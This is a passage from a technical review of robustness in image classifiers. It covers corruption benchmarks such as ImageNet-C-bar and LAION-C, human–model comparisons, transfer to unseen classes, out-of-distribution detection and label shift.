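| Training | Accuracy on CIFAR-10-C (%) | Accuracy on CIFAR-10-C-bar (%) |
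|---|---|---|
| Standard | 71.55 | 70.50 |
| Random erasing | 72.86 | 78.37 |
| Random erasing and noise | 85.01 | 81.39 |

Adding noise to the training images raised accuracy by 12 points on CIFAR-10-C but by only 3 on CIFAR-10-C-bar. The gap between the two gains was similar on CIFAR-100. Siedel and colleagues had excluded the test sets' noise types from training, so the result fits Mintun and colleagues' finding that training on similar corruptions can help even when the exact ones are absent. On TinyImageNet, which has somewhat larger images, adding noise raised accuracy by just over one point on both tests.

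By contrast, random erasing, which blanks out part of each training image, added about one point on CIFAR-10-C and eight on CIFAR-10-C-bar. CIFAR-10-C-bar therefore also favors some augmentations over others, so it isn't a neutral measure of general robustness. Improvement on both test sets is stronger evidence of general robustness than improvement on either alone.

### Recent methods on both benchmarks

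Siedel and colleagues' full method, which adds computer-generated and stylised pictures to the training set, improved accuracy on both kinds of test. The table compares standard training with the version of this method that also uses random erasing and two forms of noise.

| Dataset | Gain on the C version (points) | Gain on the C-bar version (points) |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 20.7 | 16.2 |
| CIFAR-100 | 24.9 | 15.9 |
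| TinyImageNet | 24.6 | 13.7 |

About 55% to 80% of the gain carried over to the less familiar corruptions, but the final score can still differ a lot between the tests. After longer training, the best CIFAR-100 model reached 74.9% on the fifteen standard corruptions and 64.31% on C-bar, so someone who saw only the first figure would overestimate how well the model handles a new corruption.

Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Suppress and Diversify*, tested a different method on full-size images. During the first few epochs of training, it identifies filters in the network's early layers whose outputs change little when an image is corrupted. It keeps the steadiest half and replaces the others with altered copies of the kept filters, such as flipped versions. The table gives the mCE, the error relative to a reference network, so lower is better.

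| Network or training method | ImageNet-C, before → after | ImageNet-C-bar, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 76.7 → 72.4 | 79.4 → 78.2 |
| AugMix | 72.8 → 68.1 | 74.8 → 75.4 |
| Mixup | 71.7 → 68.1 | 71.4 → 71.1 |
| ResNet-50, newer training recipe | 66.5 → 61.5 | 66.1 → 65.0 |
| ConvNeXt, newer training recipe | 53.6 → 50.7 | 53.1 → 50.1 |

Across the eleven networks and training methods that Yang and colleagues tested on the full 1,000 classes, mean corruption error (mCE) fell by an average of 3.7 points on ImageNet-C but only 1.1 on ImageNet-C-bar, where it rose slightly in four cases. ConvNeXt is a clear exception, as its mCE fell equally on both.

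Four newer, mostly small architectures did not show the same pattern on 100-class versions of the tests. The average improvement was about one point on each test, and the largest single gain, 2.9 points, was on ImageNet-C-bar. Changes this small may be partly chance. The weaker transfer on the full set is therefore a tendency of this method with certain networks, not a general rule.

The "before" figures are more encouraging for general training methods, whose improvements carried over well even to corruptions chosen to be unlike those in ImageNet-C. If the AugMix and Mixup results come from a ResNet-50, as their clean accuracy suggests, AugMix alone lowered the mCE by 3.9 points on ImageNet-C and 4.6 on ImageNet-C-bar. Mixup lowered it by 5.0 and 8.0 points, and the newer training recipe by 10.2 and 13.3. The two scales may not be exactly comparable because each depends on the reference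 network's errors.

### Corruptions in web data

All these comparisons assume that researchers know which corruptions a network has trained on, but they usually don't when the network has trained on hundreds of millions of web images. Li and colleagues found images much like those in ImageNet-C in the web collection LAION-400M by searching for the names of the corruptions and related terms. Mintun and colleagues' experiment with mixed training corruptions suggests that even a small share of such images could help a network considerably.

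The six artificial distortions that Li and colleagues designed for LAION-C are meant to avoid such prior exposure.

| Distortion | Change to the image | Level 1 | Level 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mosaic | Replaces each tile with a photo patch of similar average colour | Tiles 4 pixels wide | Tiles 28 pixels wide |
| Glitched | Shifts regions sideways and separates the colour channels | 4 regions | 20 regions |
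| Vertical Lines | Redraws the picture as short, bent line segments | 224 columns | 60 columns |
| Geometric Shapes | Covers the picture with squares, circles and stars | 150 shapes | 1,000 shapes |
| Stickers | Adds small patches from other photographs | 100 patches | 1,200 patches |
| Luminance Checkerboard | Changes the brightness of squares in a checkerboard pattern | ±50 | ±150 to 255 |

LAION-C groups 285 ImageNet classes into 16 broad ones, such as bird, boat and chair, so that people can take the same test. It has 273 photographs per broad class and applies six distortions at five levels each, which gives 131,040 images. The levels were set so that accuracy ranged from nearly perfect to chance, which is 6.25% with 16 classes. At level 5, either people or a medium-sized vision transformer performed at chance.

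The table gives accuracy averaged over the five levels. EVA-G, EVA02 and BEiT-v2 are vision transformers that learned partly by predicting hidden parts of images.

| | Mosaic | Vertical Lines | Glitched | Luminance | Shapes | Stickers | Average (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EVA-G | 48.8 | 53.6 | 70.8 | 97.2 | 81.0 | 53.4 | 67.5 |
| EVA02 | 53.6 | 58.2 | 78.2 | 93.6 | 76.4 | 40.6 | 66.8 |
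| Best person | 58.0 | 55.3 | 78.7 | 63.4 | 40.4 | 35.7 | 55.2 |
| GPT-4o | 42.8 | 45.4 | 65.1 | 80.1 | 54.2 | 36.5 | 54.1 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 34.9 | 37.0 | 46.2 | 84.4 | 60.9 | 38.1 | 50.2 |
| BEiT-v2, large | 52.4 | 44.8 | 63.2 | 70.2 | 11.8 | 43.8 | 47.7 |
| Average person | 50.8 | 43.6 | 71.0 | 53.1 | 34.3 | 29.1 | 47.0 |
| ResNet-50 | 28.0 | 18.8 | 20.8 | 23.4 | 21.2 | 7.0 | 19.9 |

EVA-G was more than three times as accurate as ResNet-50. If the distortions really are rare on the web, exposure to them during training cannot explain this lead, so the best large models have become more broadly robust.

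Web-scale training alone does not guarantee that robustness. A medium-sized transformer trained on LAION's two billion images and then fine-tuned on ImageNet averaged 36.4%, while one of similar size trained only on a large version of ImageNet averaged 47.1%. The two also differed in image resolution and patch size, so the comparison does not show that web data lowered the average.

Robustness to one kind of obstruction may also not carry over to another. BEiT-v2 did well on Stickers, which add pieces of other photographs, but was close to chance on Geometric Shapes. The Geometric Shapes figures need some caution, however, because Li and colleagues' main results give 64.4% for one large transformer, while the accuracies they list for the five levels average only 12%.

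### Is LAION-C new to the models or only hard?

Besides the search of LAION-400M, Li and colleagues give two arguments that their distortions are less familiar to web-trained models than those in ImageNet-C. One is that the same models do much worse on LAION-C. They reason that if a model solves a test almost perfectly, either it generalises very well or the test is not new to it, and that another test is probably newer if the same model does much worse on it.

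The inference is weak because difficulty and novelty are separate properties. A photograph taken in near darkness is a familiar kind of image, but it may contain too little information for anyone to name the object. Li and colleagues also chose distortions that were hard for models and set the top level to produce chance performance, so the low scores partly result from the test's design. The Luminance Checkerboard is just as artificial as the other distortions, but EVA-G classified 97.2% of its images correctly.

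The other argument uses the Fréchet distance, which compares two collections of images through their representations. If the representations have means $\mu_1$ and $\mu_2$ and covariance matrices $\Sigma_1$ and $\Sigma_2$, which describe their spread, the squared distance is

$$\|\mu_1-\mu_2\|^2+\operatorname{tr}\!\big(\Sigma_1+\Sigma_2-2(\Sigma_1\Sigma_2)^{1/2}\big).$$

Li and colleagues used a CLIP encoder and obtained a score of about 70 between LAION and LAION-C and about 40 between LAION and ImageNet-C. This score is better evidence than difficulty because it does not depend on whether a model's answers are right. But it partly reflects severity, because a stronger corruption usually moves representations further, whether or not it is common.

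The Fréchet distance also compares whole collections of images. A collection as large as LAION could contain thousands of mosaics or glitched pictures without much effect on its mean and spread. Mintun and colleagues found that distance to the nearest training example predicted error much better than distance between averages did. Searching LAION for the nearest neighbours of LAION-C images would test prior exposure more directly.

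Li and colleagues ran the training check described earlier for Stickers on all six distortions. They fine-tuned a very large vision transformer, already trained on LAION and then ImageNet, using more than 336,000 training photographs with the same distortions. The last column below gives the share of the lost accuracy that fine-tuning recovered, with the loss measured from the model's 99.8% accuracy on clean images.

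| Distortion | Before (%) | After (%) | Loss recovered (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mosaic | 45.2 | 80.6 | 65 |
| Vertical Lines | 51.2 | 93.6 | 87 |
| Glitched | 69.8 | 96.8 | 90 |
| Luminance Checkerboard | 88.2 | 97.8 | 83 |
| Geometric Shapes | 64.4 | 89.8 | 72 |
| Stickers | 24.6 | 67.4 | 57 |

Most of the lost accuracy was avoidable for every distortion, so missing information can't be the main reason for the low scores. The main reason is probably lack of training on the distortions, at least for Vertical Lines and Glitched. At the strongest level, fine-tuning raised accuracy from 19.4% to 90.0% on Vertical Lines but only from 14.7% to 47.7% on Mosaic, so more of the difficulty on Mosaic may come from missing information. Li and colleagues warn that the fine-tuned model probably relies on features that people would not use. They present the experiment as a check on the benchmark, not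 as a way to make models more robust.

Fine-tuning the same model on ImageNet-C corruptions would be a useful control. If the model had already learned to handle noise and blur from web training, fine-tuning should recover less of the loss than it did on LAION-C. A more direct test would be to remove noisy and blurred pictures from a web collection, train a model on the rest, and measure how far its ImageNet-C score falls.

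The case for replacing ImageNet-C also depends on how differently the two benchmarks rank models. Among 40 models with at least 60% accuracy on ImageNet-C, Li and colleagues found a Kendall rank correlation of 0.66 between the two sets of scores. If there are no ties, the benchmarks rank 83% of model pairs in the same order. This agreement is substantial given how little the corruptions have in common, although Li and colleagues emphasise the disagreements. ImageNet-C is therefore still useful for judging how well web-trained models handle unfamiliar distortions, though it may overstate their robustness.

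### Comparing models and people on LAION-C

To collect the human results, Li and colleagues tested students in a dark room and paid them a bonus for high accuracy. They kept data from 19 participants, who each classified 600 images. A warm-up round used other distortions, so participants had no practice with the ones in the test.

The best person beat every model on Mosaic and matched the best model on Glitched. Models led on the other four distortions, by a wide margin on Luminance Checkerboard, Geometric Shapes and Stickers.

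The comparison between the best person and the best model is uneven, however. Each participant saw two distortions, so if Li and colleagues divided participants evenly, only about six people saw each distortion, whereas the best model was chosen from 58. The best person's score at any one level also comes from only about 60 images, so its standard error is around six points at 50% accuracy. These limits matter for Vertical Lines, where the best model led by three points overall, but not for Geometric Shapes, where it led by about 40.

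Models may do better on partly covered images because they use the background. If patches hide most of a boat, for example, some water at the edge of the picture may be enough for a correct answer. Li and colleagues consider this likely for Stickers at high levels, where little of the object remains visible. A high score on those images would then show that a model can use the remaining clues well, which is useful in practice but different from recognising a damaged object.

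Li and colleagues also measured whether models and people made mistakes on the same images. Error consistency is

$$\kappa=\frac{p_o-p_e}{1-p_e},$$

where $p_o$ is the share of images on which both are right or both are wrong, and $p_e$ is the share expected if their errors were independent. If a person and a model are each right 60% of the time, chance agreement is 52% ($0.6^2+0.4^2$). If they actually agree on 70% of the images, κ is 0.375. The values for models and people stayed below about 0.45, where 1 would mean mistakes on exactly the same images. Even models that matched human accuracy therefore often failed on images that people classified correctly.

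The vision-language models GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro were evaluated on a smaller version of the test with 48,000 images. Both scored above the average person overall, and GPT-4o came within about a point of the best human average. On Stickers, both tended to name something in the added patches instead of the larger picture behind them. Both models date from 2024, so their scores are a historical reference point for newer multimodal models.

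## Does robustness carry over to classes the model has not met?

An encoder that has learned to handle corrupted images of one set of classes is also useful for corrupted images of other classes, at least when someone trains a new linear probe for them. It is harder to test whether a classifier makes sensible predictions for new classes without a new probe, because none of its possible outputs is correct. Ravula and colleagues ran both kinds of test on their student encoder and on a supervised ResNet-101 baseline.

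### The relabelled-class test

The test without help used five ImageNet classes that are not in ImageNet-100, with a similar ImageNet-100 class as the correct answer for each.

| Class shown | Answer counted as correct |
|---|---|
| Wood rabbit | Hare |
| Dungeness crab | Rock crab |
| Cup | Cocktail shaker |
| French bulldog | American Staffordshire terrier |
| Mountain bike | Moped |

The networks had no further training. One pair had trained on images with 50% to 95% of the pixels masked and was tested with 50% to 99% masked. The other pair had trained on noise with σ between 0.1 and 0.3 and was tested with σ between 0.05 and 0.5. The student scored higher than the supervised network at every masking level. Under noise, it was slightly behind at low σ and ahead at high σ. Ravula and colleagues attribute the supervised network's lead at low σ to its pretraining on the full ImageNet, which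 helps most when the noise has barely changed the image. They report these results only as curves, without exact figures for the student's lead.

They run this test because they think a network should fail gracefully. If a network that can only tell dogs from cars is given a picture of a cat, its representation should be closer to "dog" than to "car". They consider this even more important for corrupted images, because many different originals could have produced the same corrupted one. They also argue that a network with uninformative representations of new classes is probably brittle when the known classes change in appearance.

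The first argument is reasonable. A wildlife camera that reports a wood rabbit as a hare makes a smaller mistake than one that reports it as a moped. The argument about brittleness is a prediction that the test does not check. Checking it would require comparing many networks to see whether those with high relabelled-class scores also do well on unfamiliar-looking images of known classes.

### Are the chosen answers the right ones?

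Ravula and colleagues picked the pairs by hand, and some are much more clear-cut than others. In their list of ImageNet-100 classes, the hare is the only rabbit-like animal and the moped is the only two-wheeled vehicle. But the list has two crabs, so the test counts it as an error if the network calls a Dungeness crab a fiddler crab. The cup is paired with the cocktail shaker, but it is arguably just as similar to the mixing bowl, which is also on the list.

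The French bulldog is the most doubtful case because ImageNet-100 has nineteen dog breeds, including the boxer, which has a similarly short muzzle. A network that recognised every French bulldog as a dog but spread its answers evenly over the nineteen breeds would score about 5% on this class, even though all its mistakes were mild.

Ravula and colleagues also report top-5 accuracy, which counts an answer as correct if the chosen class is among the network's five highest-scoring classes. This makes the choice of a single answer less important, and they say their conclusions stay the same. Publishing how often each network gave each answer would be a fuller remedy, because readers could then judge which mistakes were reasonable.

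A network can also score well by accident. Under strong noise or masking, some networks give almost every image the same label, as one did with "bottle" in the 2018 comparison with people. A network that labelled every image "cocktail shaker" would score 20% on this test, compared with 1% for guessing among 100 classes. Because the test has only five classes, with 50 validation images each, one such default label could change the result considerably, even after averaging over ten corruption draws.

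A score on clean images of the five classes would also help. If a network labeled only 60% of clean wood rabbit images as hares, corruption could not explain the other 40%. The mildest settings in the test were 50% masking and noise with a σ of 0.05, so the noise curve starts close to clean images but the masking curve does not.

### Which stage of training were the classes new to?

The five classes were absent from the last stage of training but not from everything before it.

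| Stage | Student | Supervised network |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | CLIP: web images with captions | Full ImageNet, with labels for all five classes |
| Training on corrupted images | ImageNet-100, without labels | ImageNet-100, with labels |
| Final classifier | ImageNet-100, with labels | Learned in the previous stage |

The web images used to train CLIP almost certainly included cups, mountain bikes and French bulldogs, many with captions that named the object. The test therefore covers classes for which the networks had no corrupted examples and no available output, but not kinds of object that were absent from all their training data.

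Pretraining could have raised or lowered the supervised network's score. It gave the network good features for all five classes, which is the advantage Ravula and colleagues mention. But it also trained the network to separate each of these classes from its chosen partner. A network that has learned to tell Dungeness crabs from rock crabs may represent them quite differently, which would lower its score on this test.

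Ravula and colleagues already had a cleaner baseline from another experiment, a ResNet-101 trained from scratch on ImageNet-100 alone, which had never seen the five classes. After fine-tuning on corrupted images, it reached 70.77% accuracy on ImageNet-100 at 90% masking, compared with 74.12% for the network pretrained on the full ImageNet. They report results for this baseline only on ImageNet-100. Testing it on the five relabelled classes would have shown whether pretraining on the full ImageNet helps or hurts accuracy on them.

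### A new probe for 100 other classes

The second test measures whether the representations can be reused. Ravula and colleagues drew another 100 classes at random from the 900 they had left out to form ImageNet-100B. They froze each encoder and trained a new linear probe on corrupted, labelled images of these classes. The probe could then predict the correct class, so they did not need to choose substitutes. They did the same with four other datasets, using masking or noise of the kind each encoder had trained on. All figures are accuracy in percent.

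| Dataset | Masking: student | Masking: supervised | Noise: student | Noise: supervised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-100B | 80.09 | 67.45 | 78.66 | 69.49 |
| STL-10 | 89.44 | 81.09 | 86.30 | 82.28 |
| CIFAR-100 | 58.55 | 55.10 | 52.51 | 52.00 |
| CIFAR-10 | 80.93 | 79.83 | 76.19 | 76.52 |
| COVID chest X-rays | 84.01 | 82.07 | 79.74 | 83.54 |

Both encoders' robustness to masking clearly extends beyond the classes on which they learned it. Probes on the original encoders, which were not trained on masked images, scored below 50% on masked ImageNet-100 images. If training on masked images had taught the two encoders to handle masks only for their own 100 classes, their accuracy on ImageNet-100B should have been similarly low. The two sets of classes may differ somewhat in difficulty, but hardly by enough to explain gaps this large.

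On less similar images, the student's lead shrinks or disappears. The small CIFAR images look blurred when enlarged to 224 pixels. On the X-rays, the supervised network does better under noise. The student leads by two points there under masking, but this lead may depend on the decision threshold, because the area under the ROC curve, which does not depend on it, is 0.918 for both networks.

ImageNet-100B and the relabelled-class test measure different things. The new probe had about 1,290 labelled images per class, so it could find any useful difference in the representations, including differences the old classifier did not use. An encoder could therefore do well on ImageNet-100B and still produce odd predictions when its old classifier is given images from a new class. Mountain bikes appear in both tests, but the correct label is "mountain bike" in ImageNet-100B and "moped" in the relabelled-class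 test.

### Does supervised training leak labels into the representation?

The student's lead was larger on the new classes (ImageNet-100B) than on the old ones (ImageNet-100). On ImageNet-100, it was about 8 to 9 points under masking and at most 5.5 points for noise between 0.1 and 0.3. On ImageNet-100B, it was 12.6 points under masking and 9.2 points under noise. Ravula and colleagues say this is because supervised training leaks label information into the representation, which then suits those labels better than related but different ones.

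The mechanism is plausible, although "leak" is a slightly misleading word for it. Training a network to separate 100 classes does not require it to keep details that do not help separate them. If none of the 100 classes differ in ear shape, for example, the network can discard ear shape, and a later probe cannot recover it. The student, by contrast, is trained to reproduce all of CLIP's representation, including parts that are not needed to classify ImageNet-100.

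The experiment does not isolate this mechanism, because the networks differ in pretraining and training settings, as they did in the ImageNet-100 comparison. The supervised network was also pretrained with labels for all the ImageNet-100B classes, so fine-tuning on the first 100 classes may have made it less able to distinguish the ImageNet-100B classes.

*Concept Generalization in Visual Representation Learning* (Sariyildiz, Kalantidis and colleagues, 2020) provides better evidence by comparing 31 encoders on clean images of new classes. Most were trained only on ImageNet's 1,000 classes, some with labels and some without. The new classes came from the larger collection that ImageNet was taken from, whose 21,841 classes are arranged according to WordNet, a hierarchy of word meanings.

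Random selection, as in ImageNet-100B, leaves the distance between old and new classes to chance. ImageNet-100B contains eight breeds of dog, for instance, which are close to the nineteen in ImageNet-100. Sariyildiz and colleagues controlled this distance using Lin similarity:

$$\operatorname{sim}(a,b)=\frac{2\,\mathrm{IC}(\text{lowest common group})}{\mathrm{IC}(a)+\mathrm{IC}(b)},\qquad \mathrm{IC}(c)=-\log p(c).$$

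Here $p(c)$ is the share of all concepts in the hierarchy that fall under $c$, so a narrow group has a high information content, IC. In a hierarchy of 10,000 concepts, two single animals have a similarity of 0.67 if their smallest shared group contains 20 concepts, but only 0.10 if it contains 4,000.

They scored each new class by its similarity to the closest ImageNet class, ranked 5,146 candidates, and formed five levels of 1,000 classes each, from level 1 (closest to ImageNet) to level 5 (furthest away). For each level, they trained a linear classifier on about 1.1 million images and tested it on 50 images per class. The same formula could replace hand-picking in the relabelled-class test, although objects that are close in meaning do not always look alike.

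The table shows accuracy for encoders that all use the ResNet-50 design. Mixup blends pairs of training images and their labels, while CutMix pastes part of one image into another and mixes the labels in proportion to the area each image covers. DINO, SwAV and MoCo-v2 learn without labels.

| Training method | ImageNet (%) | Level 1 (%) | Level 2 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised | 75.8 | 67.9 | 63.1 |
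| Supervised with Mixup | 77.3 | 65.0 | 59.5 |
| Supervised with CutMix | 78.3 | 64.8 | 58.5 |
| DINO | 74.8 | 71.1 | 67.2 |
| SwAV | 74.3 | 70.2 | 66.5 |
| MoCo-v2 | 70.1 | 67.1 | 62.6 |

DINO is one point behind the supervised network on the original classes and four points ahead at level 2. Both trained on the same images with the same design, so a larger dataset like CLIP's can't explain the reversal. This supports the claim that training with labels fits the representation to the labelled classes. Mixup and CutMix fit the same pattern, since they use the labels more intensively and do better on the old classes but worse on the new ones. But training without labels is not enough by itself, as MoCo-v2 also does so and is behind the supervised network at both levels.

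The advantage also depends on how many labelled images the new classes have. With one image per class at level 1, the supervised network reached 25.9% and DINO 19.8%. The smallest tested number of images per class at which DINO outperformed the supervised network was 64 at level 1, 32 at level 2 and 16 at level 3. Ravula and colleagues' probe had far more images per class, so its results come from the conditions in which encoders trained without labels do best.

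A training method can make a model more robust to corruption but worse at generalising to new classes. Mixup was one of the training methods with a clearly lower mean corruption error on both ImageNet-C and ImageNet-C-bar, but it lowers accuracy at levels 1 and 2. Newer architectures do not necessarily help with new classes either. DeiT-S, a small vision transformer, was 3.8 points more accurate than the supervised ResNet-50 on ImageNet but only 0.1 points more accurate at level 3.

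These encoders date from 2021 or earlier, and newer ones such as DINOv3, a successor to DINO, are more accurate on ImageNet.

### New kinds of a known class

A classifier can be tested on a new kind of object that still belongs to one of its classes, such as a Dalmatian when its training images of dogs showed only poodles and terriers. The correct answer is already among its outputs, so the test needs neither a substitute answer nor a new probe.

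In *BREEDS*, Santurkar, Tsipras and Mądry (2020) built tests of this kind from ImageNet. They grouped its classes into superclasses, such as bear, boat and crab, and randomly split the classes within each one in half. The network trains on one half, with only the superclass as the label, and is tested on the other. Before grouping the classes, they revised the WordNet hierarchy by hand because it groups some things by function, such as "umbrella" and "roof" as coverings.

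This scoring avoids the problem with hand-picked pairs. Their superclass for crabs, for example, contains Dungeness, rock, fiddler and king crabs, and any of them counts as a crab. Ravula and colleagues' results could be rescored in the same way, with any of the nineteen breeds accepted for the French bulldog. The score would then measure whether a network gets the broad category right, which is closer to their stated aim of graceful failure.

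Santurkar and colleagues created four tasks, whose names give the number of superclasses. The table shows a ResNet-50's accuracy on clean images. For the last column, they retrained only the final layer on the new kinds.

| Task | Classes per superclass | Known kinds (%) | New kinds (%) | New kinds, final layer retrained (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entity-13 | 20 | 91.54 | 62.48 | 79.32 |
| Entity-30 | 8 | 89.26 | 51.18 | 77.60 |
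| Living-17 | 4 | 92.40 | 58.22 | 85.96 |
| Non-living-26 | 4 | 88.13 | 41.82 | 76.58 |

Accuracy fell by 29 to 46 points on the new kinds, and retraining the final layer recovered 17 to 35 of those points. The retrained figures are slightly too high because Santurkar and colleagues chose the learning rate by test accuracy. The gap between the last two columns still shows why a good result with a new probe, as on ImageNet-100B, is weak evidence of how the old classifier would answer.

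People handled new kinds of object much better than the networks did. Online workers saw example images from two unnamed groups and sorted new images into those groups. Their accuracy fell only slightly when the new images showed kinds of object that were not in the examples, and in two of the four tasks the drop was within the margin of error. The best network sorted the known kinds more accurately than people did, but it was less accurate than people on the new kinds.

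Santurkar and colleagues also tested whether training on corrupted images helps. Gaussian noise with a σ of 0.2 made results worse. On Living-17, a ResNet-18 trained with noise scored 80.13% on clean images of the known kinds and 46.16% on the new kinds, compared with 92.01% and 58.21% after standard training. It kept 58% of its accuracy instead of 63%, and the share was also lower on the other three tasks. The smaller share may not be specific to noise, because less accurate networks generally kept less of their accuracy in these tests. Random erasing changed accuracy on the new kinds by less than 1.5 points in either direction.

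All these test images were clean, so the experiment does not show whether corruption does more damage to new kinds than to known ones. Adding the same corruption to both halves of the test would answer that. With $a$ for accuracy, the extra damage is

$$(a_{\text{new, clean}}-a_{\text{new, corrupted}})-(a_{\text{known, clean}}-a_{\text{known, corrupted}}).$$

If noise lowered accuracy from 92% to 80% on known classes and from 58% to 40% on new ones, the drop would be 6 points larger on the new classes. A report should also give the share of accuracy lost, here 13% and 31%, because accuracy on new classes starts lower and has less room to fall.

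### Naming new classes without labelled images

Zero-shot classification assigns images to classes for which the classifier has had no labelled examples. CLIP does this with a second encoder that turns text into vectors. A user writes a short description of each class, such as "a photo of a French bulldog", and CLIP chooses the description whose vector is most similar to the image's representation. These vectors replace the linear probe's weights, so adding a class requires only its name.

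When a classifier has only class names to go on, corrupted images test how it handles corruption and unseen classes together. *Prototype-Based Test-Time Adaptation of Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports that CLIP, used this way without adaptation, averaged 25.7% accuracy on ImageNet-C. Because CLIP also makes mistakes on clean images, only the drop from its clean accuracy measures the effect of the corruption.

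"Zero-shot" means that a model was given no labelled examples of the test classes, not that it never saw them in training. CLIP's training captions probably covered most ImageNet classes. Sariyildiz and colleagues warn that the training data of the web-trained encoders in their comparison may also have included the supposedly new classes. A zero-shot score on corrupted images therefore measures how well a model can name classes without a labelled training set, which is useful in practice, but it is weak evidence about unfamiliar objects.

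A zero-shot test would suit Ravula and colleagues' student particularly well. The student reproduces CLIP's image representations, so its output could be compared directly with CLIP's text vectors. The two models' image representations are fairly compatible, since a probe trained on CLIP's representations of clean images also worked well on the student's. Such a test could include "Dungeness crab" and "rock crab" as separate answers, without hand-picked substitutes or new training images.

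### Recognising that a class is new

For some uses, a classifier should give no answer when shown an unknown object. A medical system shown a disease outside its list should refer the case to a doctor, not name the most similar disease on the list. Recognising such inputs is called open-set recognition or out-of-distribution (OOD) detection. The relabelled-class test rewards the opposite behaviour, giving full credit to a network that labels a French bulldog as an American Staffordshire terrier with 99% confidence.

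A detector gives each image a score $s$ for how familiar it seems. A simple choice is the probability that the classifier assigns to its top answer. The usual measure of success is the area under the ROC curve, or AUROC, which is the chance that a random image of a known class scores higher than a random image of a new class:

$$\text{AUROC}=P\big(s(x_{\text{known}})>s(x_{\text{new}})\big).$$

A perfect detector has an AUROC of 1, and guessing gives 0.5. Suppose three clean images of known classes score 0.9, 0.8 and 0.6, and two images of new classes score 0.7 and 0.3. The image of a known class has the higher score in five of the six pairs, so the AUROC is 0.83.

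Now suppose that noise lowers the scores of the three known images to 0.65, 0.5 and 0.4. The known image then scores higher in only three of the six pairs, so the AUROC is 0.5. The detector is now no better than chance, and corruption accuracy would not reveal this, because the classifier may still name all three objects correctly.

Full-spectrum OOD detection tests for this problem by adding corrupted or otherwise altered images of known classes and still counting them as known. In the example, pooling the clean and noisy images gives an AUROC of 0.67. A detector that rejects anything unusual can do well in an ordinary test, where all the known images are clean, but it will do badly in this one. To do well, a detector must ignore changes in image quality but still respond to changes in the object. A complete test would also corrupt images of the new classes, since otherwise a detector could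 learn that noise is a sign of a known class.

### Does invariance pass from one class to another?

Unlike these tests, *Do Deep Networks Transfer Invariances Across Classes?* (Zhou, Tajwar and colleagues, 2022) directly measures whether a network that has learned to ignore a change in some classes also ignores it in others. It uses datasets in which some classes have thousands of images and others only a handful. The training sets made from Kuzushiji-49, a collection of handwritten Japanese characters in 49 classes, each had 7,864 images, with 4,828 in the largest class and five in the smallest.

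They altered every image once, by rotating it, changing the brightness of its background, or thickening or thinning the strokes. These changes apply to every character in the same way, so a network could in principle learn to ignore them from the large classes and do the same for the small ones. To measure whether it did, they compared the class probabilities $p$ that the network gives for an image with the probabilities $q$ that it gives after another random alteration:

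$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p\,\|\,q)=\sum_k p_k\ln\frac{p_k}{q_k}.$$

The result is zero if the probabilities stay the same. If they change from 0.9 and 0.1 to 0.6 and 0.4, it is about 0.23. Zhou and colleagues averaged this value over the test images of each class and repeated the experiment with 30 different assignments of characters to class sizes, so the result does not depend on which characters were rare.

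For all three alterations, the smaller the class, the more the network's output changed. Showing the small classes more often during training reduced the problem but did not remove it, because this only repeats the same few altered images. The pattern also remained when every class had the same number of original characters and the large classes differed only in having more altered versions of them. The networks therefore seem to have needed varied examples within each class.

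Zhou and colleagues then trained a second network to imitate the alterations without giving it the class, and used it to create new versions of the training images. With a training method designed for classes of unequal size, accuracy averaged over classes rose from 50.44% to 56.76% for changes in stroke thickness. Using the true alteration instead gave 60.37%. On German traffic signs, where lighting and weather vary naturally, accuracy rose from 77.25% to 81.39%. Accuracy did not improve on iNaturalist, a collection of more than 8,000 species, possibly because the second network could not preserve the details that distinguish the species.

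These results seem to conflict with the 80% that Ravula and colleagues' student reached on masked images of new classes, but the experiments differ. Ravula and colleagues started the student from a pretrained encoder, trained it on 100 classes of similar size, and applied a new random mask each time they used an image. Zhou and colleagues trained small networks from scratch and altered each image only once. They also measured changes in the final output, which can be unstable for a rare class even if the encoder's representation is steady, because the classifier has few examples for placing the boundary, while the student's new probe had plenty.

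The two findings are compatible if an encoder can learn from varied enough training to handle a corruption across classes, while the final classifier still needs examples of each class. Neither experiment proves this. Zhou and colleagues' smallest classes had five images, so none were unseen, and their alterations did not include noise or masking. A direct test would train one encoder on corrupted images of some classes and clean images of the rest, then compare how much the same corruption changes its representations of each group.

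## What happens when class proportions and image quality change together?

In winter, a wildlife camera may record more hares and also take noisier pictures because the nights are longer. Its images then differ in both class proportions and quality from those taken in summer. *A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* (2026) notes that changes in real data often combine in this way. Methods that handle one of these changes well can fail when the other is present.

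### Label shift in the standard sense

Let $p$ be the distribution of the training data and $q$ that of the new data. Label shift, a change in class proportions alone, then means that

$$q(y)\neq p(y),\qquad q(x\mid y)=p(x\mid y).$$

In *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors*, Lipton, Wang and Smola (2018) give the example of a pneumonia outbreak. More patients have the disease, but it looks the same on an X-ray as before.

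Corruption does not fit this definition, because a noisy photograph of a hare looks different from a clean one, so $q(x\mid y)$ changes. Unseen classes do not fit either, because the method of Lipton and colleagues requires every class in the new data to occur in the training data. Otherwise there is no $p(x\mid y)$ to compare with. The relabelled-class test therefore does not test label shift in this sense.

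True label shift can change a classifier's overall accuracy even if the classifier handles each class exactly as before. If $a_y$ is the accuracy on class $y$, overall accuracy is the weighted average

$$\text{accuracy}=\sum_y q(y)\,a_y.$$

Suppose a classifier recognises 95% of hares and 75% of mopeds. Its accuracy is 85% with equal numbers of each, 91% if four in five images show hares, and 79% if four in five show mopeds.

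A change in class proportions can hide the effect of a corruption. If noise lowers accuracy to 90% on hares and 65% on the other class, but nine in ten of the noisy images show hares, overall accuracy is 87.5%. That is higher than the 85% the classifier scored on clean, balanced images, even though it does worse on both classes. Reporting accuracy for each class, or the unweighted average over classes, shows the drop.

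Class proportions in the training data can affect accuracy much less than image noise does. *Beyond the Loss Curve* (2026) varied the class proportions and the noise in the training images separately. Noise with a σ of 0.15 lowered accuracy by about 20 points, while changes in class proportions lowered it by less than 0.3 points on average. The test set was always the same, so the experiment did not measure the effect of changing the proportions of the test classes.

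### Estimating class proportions from predictions

The operator of a classifier usually has no labels for new images and so can't count the classes directly. Counting predictions gives a biased answer, because some of them are wrong. Lipton and colleagues correct the count with black-box shift estimation, which needs only the classifier's outputs.

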